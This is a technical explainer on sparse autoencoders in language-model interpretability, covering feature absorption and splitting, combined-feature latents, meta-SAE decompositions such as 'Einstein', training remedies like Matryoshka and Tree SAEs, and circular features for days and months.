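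One SAE, trained on layer 3, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fires. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

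To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated latents, setting each one to zero, and measured the output score for the correct letter minus the average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. For this word, therefore, the model depends on the S direction in the "short" latent.

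Such gaps make it harder to control a model through its latents. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. Even in the SAEs where this worked best, it succeeded completely for some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if other latents also represent the letter.

### Telling a split from a gap

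A latent can also miss some words because of ordinary feature splitting, which is less troubling. In another of the SAEs, one latent fires on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Both latents are easy to find and describe, and together they detect the letter well.

*A is for Absorption* distinguishes such splits from absorption using k-sparse probing, which selects the k most useful latents for a task and trains a probe on only those. The researchers counted an additional latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is 1 for a detector with no false alarms or omissions.) For L, adding a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, every additional latent, including the second, added less than 0.01.

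To count a case as absorption, they required all of the following:

- Every latent in the split fails to fire on a word that the full probe classifies correctly.
- The latent with the largest ablation effect points at least slightly along the probe's direction.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the full probe correctly identifies. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, so enlarging a dictionary to find missing latents can make existing ones less reliable.

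The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By around layer 18, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

### Why strict hierarchies don't survive

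Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a more general result that makes no assumption about how the data arose. In an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another latent is active. The proof applies to an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length 1, whose activations can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss.

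For two latents, the condition compares the angle between their columns with how they fire. It uses the child's activation on an input divided by its average over all inputs, minus 1, which equals −1 whenever the child is off. For the dictionary to be optimal, the negative of the columns' cosine similarity must lie within the range of values this quantity takes on inputs where the parent is off.

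If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, that range is the single value −1. The cosine similarity must then be exactly 1, so the two latents would need to point in the same direction. Any strict hierarchy with two distinct directions therefore fails the condition.

The earlier arithmetic gives the same answer. Suppose both features have strength 1 and their directions have cosine similarity r. Moving a small fraction δ of the parent's direction into the child's column reduces the parent latent's activation by δ and raises the child latent's by about rδ. Their combined activation therefore falls by about (1 − r)δ on every input with both features, which is positive unless the directions are identical.

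Independent sparse features can meet the condition, and so can mutually exclusive categories. Feature splitting replaces a "dog" latent with latents for mutually exclusive breeds. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs that have no latent of their own, which also makes the categories exclusive. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting with a leftover category.

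Dorrell also checked an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated the condition. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired very widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired.

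This check can't rule out near-hierarchies. A sparse latent's average activation is tiny, so a single input on which the child fires without its parent will often extend the range enough for the pair to pass. The theory also gives only necessary conditions, and ordinary SAEs have a simpler encoder than the idealised one.

A sparsity penalty can also favour keeping the parent instead of the children. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026) also call this absorption in *HiPACE*, although the result is nearly the opposite. Suppose k children of one parent are active at once, each with its own component of squared size α², and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Using one parent latent instead of k child latents gives a lower loss if λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With only one active child there is no such threshold, because replacing one latent with another doesn't reduce the penalty.

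### Splitting as evidence about the network

Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had several base64 latents where the smallest had one. The lack of a general latent is weak evidence that the network has only the finer features, because training pushes an SAE with enough latents to remove a general latent even if the network does have a general feature. Dorrell also concludes that splitting is not evidence against hierarchies in the network.

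Splitting doesn't show that the network has a general feature either. For first letters, the evidence for one comes from outside the dictionary. The probe finds a "starts with S" direction, and the ablations show that the model uses it. The probe alone would be weaker evidence, since probes can also find categories that are present in the activations but never used by the network.

These results support part of Till's account of splitting. The sparsity penalty does produce latents that combine a general direction with a specific one. Each family of latents still has to be tested separately to see whether it arose this way. For base64, the equivalent test would be to find a general base64 direction and remove it from each of the finer latents.

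### Making a small dictionary work on its own

Absorption depends on a mismatch between encoder and decoder, because the parent latent's encoder direction is p − c while its decoder direction is p. Tying the encoder and decoder together is a possible remedy. In *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from the same project, tied SAEs recovered parents and children correctly in toy data when they had at least as many latents as features. With fewer latents, they mixed the features. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of absorption, perhaps because the model has more features than the SAEs have latents.

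Matryoshka SAEs instead change the training objective by grouping the latents into nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. Nabeshima's version, proposed in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, chooses the sizes of the inner dictionaries at random. It avoided absorption completely in a toy model and reduced it in a small language model trained on children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues developed the idea independently and tested it on Gemma 2 2B, where it greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

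The four-feature example shows why this works. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the parent latent, and the full dictionary has both the parent and child latents.

- **Without absorption:** the inner dictionary misses c on 5% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.05.
- **With absorption:** it outputs nothing on those inputs and misses p + c, which has a squared length of 2, so the error is 0.10.

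Absorption reduces the weighted L1 penalty by about 0.08λ across the two dictionaries, where λ is the penalty's weight. It lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.6, and the original toy experiment used 0.00003.

But a small dictionary doesn't necessarily learn the parent's exact direction. With the same frequencies, and ignoring biases and the two unrelated features, the best single direction leans about 13° from the parent towards the child. Using this direction instead of the parent's reduces the error from 0.05 to about 0.038. *Broken Latents* reports this kind of mixing in an SAE with one latent, trained on a parent, its two children and an unrelated feature. The latent combined the parent with both children but not the unrelated feature. According to the post, the mixing may be milder when the parent usually occurs without any given child.

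Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this problem hedging and found that it is worse in narrower SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because they contain narrow dictionaries. Adjusting the weight given to each nested dictionary improves the balance, but both problems remain. Dorrell's theory also predicts hedging, because an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent has to include some of the labrador direction in "dog".

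### Penalising overlapping latents

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the dictionary flat and adds a penalty calculated over a batch of inputs. For each latent, it adds the L2 norm of the latent's activations across the batch to that of the latent with the most similar decoder column, then multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of the two columns.

With the toy frequencies, this counteracts L1. For a batch of N inputs, the sum of the two square roots is about 0.72√N for the faithful solution and 0.76√N for the absorbed one, so absorption is now penalised more. The sum alone would still be lower with mild absorption, since moving a third of the parent's direction into the child's column reduces it to 0.71√N. Multiplying by the squared cosine similarity fixes this, because the faithful solution's columns are at right angles and its penalty is therefore zero.

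Jin and colleagues compared four methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 100 were active on average. One of the methods, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder columns directly. The figures are averages over five training runs. A preservation score of 1 means using the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

| Method | Absorption rate | Preservation of predictions | Average highest similarity to another column |
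|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 | 0.104 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.099 |

The paper describes its own method, C2R, as the best of the four on absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate is about half as high. Elsewhere, the paper discounts the Matryoshka results because of their poorer reconstruction, although the preservation scores differ by only 0.003. C2R's clearer advantage is that its decoder columns overlap less.

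Reducing overlap doesn't always improve accuracy, however. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, distinct but related words had similar directions, and a method that penalises similar columns could distort or merge those directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

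*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent to a parent and allows it to fire only when the parent does, so the parent can't switch off completely when the child is active. Each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, also has to reconstruct the input. On GPT-2 small, absorption was about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better. The main drawback was that many latents never fired, even though training periodically moved inactive children to other parents.

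Two latents can fire together without being related in meaning. One parent in a Tree SAE responds mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but one of its children responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent is weakly active on these political words, and any activation above zero lets the child fire. Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test. They train a probe to find the child's direction and check whether both latents' decoder columns align with it. More Tree SAE pairs than Matryoshka pairs passed, but some still failed.

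A tree of features allows each child only one parent, but "poodle" might belong under both "dog" and "curly-haired animal". Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tested this limitation with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Tree SAE and a similar method called HSAE each identified the correct parent for only two of the eight single-parent features, and neither could represent two parents. The researchers' own method, AG-SAE, compares whole sets of possible parents and identified the correct set for all 24 features.

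On Gemma 2 2B, absorption was 51.4% for an ordinary SAE, 12.7% for Matryoshka, 10.2% for HSAE, 9.2% for AG-SAE and 5.1% for Tree SAE. But only 19% of the Tree SAE relations that Shen and colleagues sampled passed all their checks of reliability and meaning, compared with 70% for AG-SAE. A dictionary can therefore have low absorption without having found the right hierarchy. Tree SAE also had about 41 active latents per input instead of 50, which Shen and colleagues say gave it an advantage on absorption. *A is for Absorption*, however, found more absorption in sparser SAEs.

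AG-SAE can also partly reverse absorption in an already trained SAE. It estimates how much of each parent's direction the child's column contains, removes that part and raises the parent's activation to compensate. In principle, this leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A single update reduced one measure of absorption from 42.1% to 28.1%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. The network didn't change, which fits the view that absorption comes from how the SAE divides up the activations.

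### Recovering known hierarchies at scale

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test with known features. Its synthetic data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of those features belong to 128 trees. Each tree starts with one feature, and each feature above the bottom level has four children, at most one of which can be active at a time. Some features are also correlated. The standard test uses SAEs with 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect any SAE to have fewer latents than a language model has features.

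No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, reaching an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent served as a detector for its closest feature, even though they reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but had much poorer latents. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstruction further but made them match the true features less well.

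Every feature in this test is a linear direction by construction, so the errors can't come from features of another form. They also can't all come from hierarchy, because the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and the features are also correlated and in superposition. Probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect most of these features accurately, but the SAEs don't fully separate that information into individual latents.

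## Combinations of features learned as single units

Absorption affects parent and child features, such as "dog" and "poodle". An SAE may also combine features that vary independently, such as colour and shape, by learning one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The main cause is again the sparsity penalty.

### One active latent instead of two

Suppose a network has directions for red, blue, triangle and square, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Every input has one colour and one shape, both at strength 1. An SAE with four latents and no decoder bias can reconstruct every input exactly in either of these ways:

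| The four latents | Active per input | L1 cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, triangle, square | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Red triangle, red square, blue triangle, blue square | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Decoder columns have length 1, so the "red triangle" column is the sum of the red and triangle directions divided by √2, and the latent has to fire at strength √2 to restore the sum. An ordinary encoder can produce this value by adding the strengths of red and triangle, multiplying the total by √2 and subtracting √2. A red triangle then gives √2, a red square or a blue triangle gives 0, and a blue square gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0. The combined latents are sparser by either measure and reconstruct just as well, so nothing in the training loss favours separate latents for colour and shape.

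These inputs determine the difference between the red and blue directions, but not the red direction itself. Adding any vector to both colour directions and subtracting it from both shape directions leaves every input unchanged, because each input contains exactly one colour and one shape.

The two dictionaries are the same size only because there are two colours and two shapes. In general, n colours and m shapes need n + m separate latents or n × m combined ones. With ten of each, that is 20 against 100, and with a hundred of each, 200 against 10,000. A small dictionary has room only for the separate latents, a very large one can replace them all with combined latents, and one in between can use its spare latents for the most common combinations. The number of latents can therefore keep growing after the SAE has found every feature.

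The rarity of combinations partly limits how many are learned as single units. Two independent features that are each active on one token in a thousand are both active on only one token in a million. But concepts that occur about once in a million tokens usually had their own latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a combination this rare might get one too.

### Rare features against common combinations

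Till's post, *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, uses this incentive to explain latents such as one for "the" in physics. Till roughly defines a true feature as a direction that meets three conditions. It encodes one reasonably clear quantity, switching it on or off changes the model's output in an understandable way, and it is in its most atomic form, so an arbitrary mixture of two true features doesn't count as another. A "red triangle" latent could meet the first two conditions and fail the third.

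Latents for combinations can also take the place of latents for other features. Till imagines an SAE with three latents and a network with three features, two of them common and often active together, and the third rare. The SAE may learn one latent for each common feature alone and one for the pair. The rare feature then has no latent, and its existence can't be inferred from the dictionary.

We can roughly estimate how rare the feature must be for the pair to get the latent instead. This calculation is not from the post, and it assumes features of strength 1 at right angles and a penalty weight λ of 0.1. Giving the rare feature a latent reduces the loss by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs, while giving the pair a latent reduces it by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs. The pair therefore gets the latent if it is more than about 16 times as common as the rare feature. At λ = 0.01,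 this threshold rises to about 170 times.

A weaker sparsity penalty helps the SAE learn the rare feature but also reduces the pressure for a sparse description, and Till doubted that any setting would achieve both. Adding a fourth latent solves the problem only if the two common features always appear in the same proportions. Otherwise, the SAE may use the extra latent for the same pair in a different proportion.

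Till proposed penalising latents whose decoder columns point in similar directions. The columns for "red triangle" and "red square" share the red direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while those for "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular. Similarly, the column for "the" in mathematics should be close to a sum of the columns for "the" and for mathematics. If the network's features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should worsen reconstruction only slightly. When a commenter quickly tried such a penalty on a one-layer model, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828.

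### Two pairs of features in a plane

Leask and colleagues cite a toy experiment by Anders and colleagues (2024) that tested whether SAEs learn combinations of features as single units. It used the 2022 toy model with two hidden dimensions and four features in two pairs, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Each input contained exactly one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. Feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1. In one version of the data, the colour and shape always had the same strength, and in the other, their strengths were independent.

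The toy network placed the two colours opposite each other on one axis and the two shapes opposite each other on the perpendicular axis, as with other anticorrelated features. It did this even though each feature appeared in half of all inputs.

The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's hidden vectors, using 25 settings of learning rate and L1 weight. Most latents pointed diagonally, between a colour and a shape. With matched strengths, only one of the five SAEs trained at a typical setting found any of the original features. The researchers expected fewer combinations with independent strengths, but they found cleaner ones at almost every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low L1 weight found original features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations.

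They also tried two versions of Till's penalty on similar directions. Neither helped, because the penalty can't distinguish the four diagonals from the four original directions. In a plane, the directions within each set are either opposite or at right angles to one another.

### When the activations favour one basis

A commenter objected that the SAE had not failed, because it receives only points in a plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes them equally well. The experimenters chose to call one axis colour and the other shape, and that choice is not in the data.

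The four combinations are equally common, so the points vary by the same amount in every direction. PCA therefore does not single out the diagonals, although the L1 penalty does favour them. This rules out another commenter's argument that the data favour the diagonals because these are the principal components.

We can calculate this preference by assuming four latents and exact reconstruction. For a point (x, y), latents along the original axes cost |x| + |y|, and latents along the diagonals cost √2 times the larger of |x| and |y|. The average costs, which are not from the post, are:

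| Inputs | Original axes | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, matched strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One colour and one shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Points spread evenly over a disc | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One feature on its own | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With matched strengths, every point lies on a diagonal, and the combinations are arguably the real features of the data, a criticism one of the experimenters accepted. With independent strengths, the points fill a square, whose corners are further from the centre than its sides, so using the diagonals as features lowers the loss by about 6%. Only the disc fits the first commenter's description of data with no preferred basis.

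The last row shows that the original axes become preferable overall if more than about 22% of inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. This may be why *A is for Absorption* found that an SAE recovered four independent features exactly. Those features mostly occurred alone, and the SAE had only four latents, which left none for combinations.

Anders and colleagues also tried adding inputs that contained only one feature. When these made up 75% of the inputs, more of the SAEs found the original features, but many still didn't. The original axes had a lower loss than the diagonals in this setting (0.63 versus 0.77), so the remaining failures probably come from training. Till had noticed that few SAEs in the matched-strength experiment came close to the best solution, and suspected that such a small model gets stuck in poor ones.

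The objection holds for some datasets but not in general. Even the square contains information about the original axes, because the colour and shape values are statistically independent, while coordinates along the diagonals are dependent. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, uses this kind of information. An SAE with an L1 penalty is instead trained to keep activations small, which here leads to it learning the diagonals.

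### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real language models. They wanted to know whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of units, which they define as unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Its method, called stitching, adds the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, and the paper calls it a reconstruction latent.

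There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. A latent counted as novel if its decoder column had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder column in the smaller SAE. They chose this threshold after comparing similarity with the change in error, and used 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The number of novel latents therefore depends partly on the threshold.

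Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest SAE. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs.

The researchers grouped similar latents from the two SAEs and swapped each group as a whole, so that they could insert the reconstruction latents without counting anything twice. This usually reduced the number of active latents. Its effect on reconstruction is less clear, because the researchers report an average improvement in the main text but write in an appendix caption that swaps generally increase the error.

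Adding novel latents makes the description less sparse, but swapping the others makes it sparser, and the two effects roughly balance across the full set of SAEs. As the number of latents grows from 3,072 to 98,304, the average number active stays between 42 and 44, while the error falls from 1.89 to 1.14. Describing familiar information with fewer active latents seems to leave room for new information.

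Ordinary feature splitting would link one latent in the smaller SAE to several in the larger one. Some groups also contained the reverse, a latent in the larger SAE that closely resembled several in the smaller one. We'd expect this if the larger SAE had combined "blue" and "square" into a single "blue square" latent, although a latent that lies between two related concepts could also resemble both.

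### Dividing "Einstein"

If a latent combines several features, its decoder column should be a sum of a few more basic directions. To look for these directions, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of one GPT-2 SAE rather than on the language model's activations. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructs each column from about four of them.

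Many of the results make sense:

| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, activities and actions |
| Android (the operating system) | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

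The researchers tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Latents in a large SAE can therefore be partly described as combinations of latents in a small one.

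The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explains just 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by the same team, lists weights between 0.19 and 0.31 for the six parts of "Einstein". If those six directions were at right angles, they would account for only about 37% of the squared length of the Einstein column. The post says that Einstein is more than the sum of these parts, and that the remainder could be unique to Einstein or could divide further.

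The post also includes a case of feature splitting, in which a latent for "talk" in one SAE becomes seven latents in an SAE twice the size. The original latent has a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. Most of the seven finer latents have that meta-latent plus others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for "let's" and "I want to", so they look like combinations of a general feature with grammatical ones. But this meta-SAE was trained on the columns of all eight SAEs, and latents similar to those in the smaller SAEs appear repeatedly in that training set. The researchers suspect that this repetition is largely why "talk" has its own meta-latent.

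Swapping latents in GPT-2 tests more directly whether the meta-latents affect the language model's answers. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed the model's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all at once. Exchanging only some of the meta-latents made the model prefer French and the euro while keeping Tokyo in Japan and Asia, which swapping whole latents couldn't do.

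This evidence is limited, however, because the researchers found the edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they achieved only four of the 15 possible sets of changes. The meta-latents' labels are also a poor guide to their effects. In some successful edits, removing the meta-latent for references to Japan left Tokyo in Japan, while adding one for the letters "-us" helped to move it to France.

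### Which properties fail

The smaller SAEs are incomplete, since larger ones contain novel latents that improve the reconstruction. The reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents, so there is no sign that the largest SAE is complete either. If we accept the meta-SAE decompositions, the larger SAEs' latents are not atomic. Enlarging the dictionary to make it more complete therefore tends to make its latents less atomic.

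The evidence on uniqueness is mixed. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, but SAEs of different sizes gave different descriptions. The results don't favour any one size. In tests that used a single latent to classify text, the best size depended on the dataset. These findings don't rule out a unique set of features in the network, and a theorem can guarantee uniqueness under certain conditions.

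Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and no SAEs as large as those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

### Training against combinations

Two later methods try to prevent combinations during training. In the first, *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty much like Till's to SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Comparing every pair of columns would be too slow, so they divided the latents into eight random blocks at each step and penalised each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the block. With an average of 70 active latents, absorption was 65% lower and composition 15% lower than in ordinary SAEs, but reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

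The small effect on composition is hard to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues measured it with a meta-SAE. Columns that share less with their neighbours are probably harder for a meta-SAE to reconstruct, whether or not they represent simpler features.

Levinson (2026) in *MetaSAEs* instead trained the main SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised any latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. An automated score for how well descriptions fit the latents rose by 7.6%, although only 51.6% of latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

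The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also". Three latents for different uses of "let" likewise replaced a single one. Each new latent is narrower than the one it replaced, so a method designed to break up combinations produced something that looks like feature splitting. Levinson concedes that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent even if a meta-SAE can decompose it.

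### When a combination is a real unit

That concession suggests a broader reply to the meta-SAE results. A language model has to represent facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being German, famous and a scientist, so it may well have a feature for Einstein. That feature's direction could still overlap with the directions for "German" and "scientist".

Distinct features had overlapping directions in Prieto and colleagues' word networks, and the vectors for the canary and the salmon shared parts in Saxe and colleagues' network. A meta-SAE trained on such directions could find the shared parts, but that wouldn't make "canary" merely a combination of them. A commenter on the meta-SAE post similarly worried that a small, somewhat inaccurate meta-SAE might work even on an ideal dictionary. One of the researchers replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE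 would have nothing to find. This is a stricter standard for a unit than requiring only that the network treat it as one.

A better guide is what the rest of the network can do with a representation. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares a network that has one unit for each coloured shape with a network that has separate units for colours and shapes. Suppose a later neuron has to respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. If each combination has its own unit, the neuron can add up the two units it needs.

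With separate units, no weighted sum will do. The score for each object is a colour weight plus a shape weight, so

score(black circle) + score(white triangle) = score(black triangle) + score(white circle)

because both sides contain the same four weights. If both scores on the left are above the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The separate units are more economical and generalise to new combinations, but they can't support this neuron directly.

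Olah also notes that a linear probe could detect "red" in the network with only combined units by adding up all the units that include red.

A researcher can test for a combined unit in a language model by intervening on the supposed parts and checking whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, do this with existing sparse autoencoder latents. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents, keep or remove their contributions in hundreds of combinations, and measure how the model's output changes. They then calculate how much of the variation in output is not explained by the sum of the latents' individual effects.

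The effects were mostly additive. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, an additive model typically left about 2% of the variation unexplained. The figure was about 12% when the researchers rotated the contributions into arbitrary directions with the same total, and the learned latents did better than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. Including pairs of latents also improved predictions in all 18, so some latents have joint effects beyond the sum of their individual effects.

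A joint effect shows that the model responds to a combination, but not where it represents that combination. The layer under study might have only separate features for "red" and "triangle", with a later layer detecting when both are present. Purely additive effects would be evidence against a combined unit, at least for the behaviour tested.

Another test is to add a word to a phrase and see which latents stay on. If the network and the SAE both represent "yellow" and "shovel" separately, the latents for "shovel" should stay on in "yellow shovel". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) confirmed that sufficiently wide SAEs come close to this on synthetic data with known features. In language models, adding up to five adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20–60% of the latents active on the noun.

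A latent for "yellow shovel" could cause such losses by replacing the one for "shovel". But an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the size used in the main experiment, can't have one for every adjective-noun pair, so combinations are unlikely to explain most of the losses. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. The losses may therefore partly reflect a real change in how the network represents the noun as it processes the phrase.

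The most informative part of the "Einstein" decoder column is the remainder that the meta-latents don't reconstruct. A researcher could remove that remainder from the model's activations, keep the parts for "German", "famous" and "scientist", and prompt the model with questions about relativity. If the answers still fit Einstein, the latent is probably just a convenient combination of those parts. If the answers mix up Einstein and Max Planck, and removing a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the remainder carries information that the named parts don't. That information might still be a general feature that the meta-SAE failed to learn, such as one for relativity, so the researcher would also have to check whether the remainder appears in the decoder columns for other physicists.

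## Features that vary continuously

If a network has a finite list of features, a growing dictionary should eventually run out of child features and combinations to learn. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as an angle, a temperature or a date, splitting can continue indefinitely. A network may represent such a quantity along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, which a dictionary can always divide into smaller pieces.

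### Tiling a circle

Suppose a network represents an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius 1, and all angles are equally common. An SAE has n latents whose decoder columns point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, and only the nearest latent fires. For a point at an angle φ from the nearest column, the best activation is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaged over the arc that each latent covers, the error is

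½ × (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

or about 3.3/n² when n is large. Each doubling of the dictionary therefore cuts the error roughly fourfold:

| Latents | Mean squared error with one latent active | Average L1 cost of exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 0.0032 | 1.003 |

No row gives the true number of features. The latents' positions are also arbitrary, because rotating them all by the same angle doesn't change any value in the table.

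Two perpendicular axes describe the circle exactly, with cos θ along one and sin θ along the other. These coordinates can be negative, but the latents of an ordinary SAE can't, so an SAE needs four latents to represent them, one for each direction along each axis. It can then reconstruct every point perfectly, with two latents active for nearly all points.

The right-hand column shows why training may not settle on the axes. With an ideal encoder, a larger dictionary can also reconstruct every point exactly by mixing the two nearest latents. These latents are closer to the point than the axes are, so they need less total activation. A "red triangle" latent saves activation in the same way, but on a circle there is always another direction between any two latents.

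### Circles for days and months

The best-known examples in language models come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. Any pair of ordinary features would meet this definition, so they also ask whether the feature is irreducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the space divides its coordinates into two groups in either of these ways:

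- **Independent groups:** the values in one group carry no information about those in the other. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- **A mixture:** the feature consists of separate cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would fit if each breed had its own axis and only one was active at a time.

A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing cos θ determines sin θ except for its sign, and this remains true however we rotate the axes. Also, no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

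Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder columns, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting points. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

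To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to the position of another day or month on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

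A circle alone would be weaker evidence. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions despite having circles for both, and the months formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' networks simply because of how the words co-occur. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

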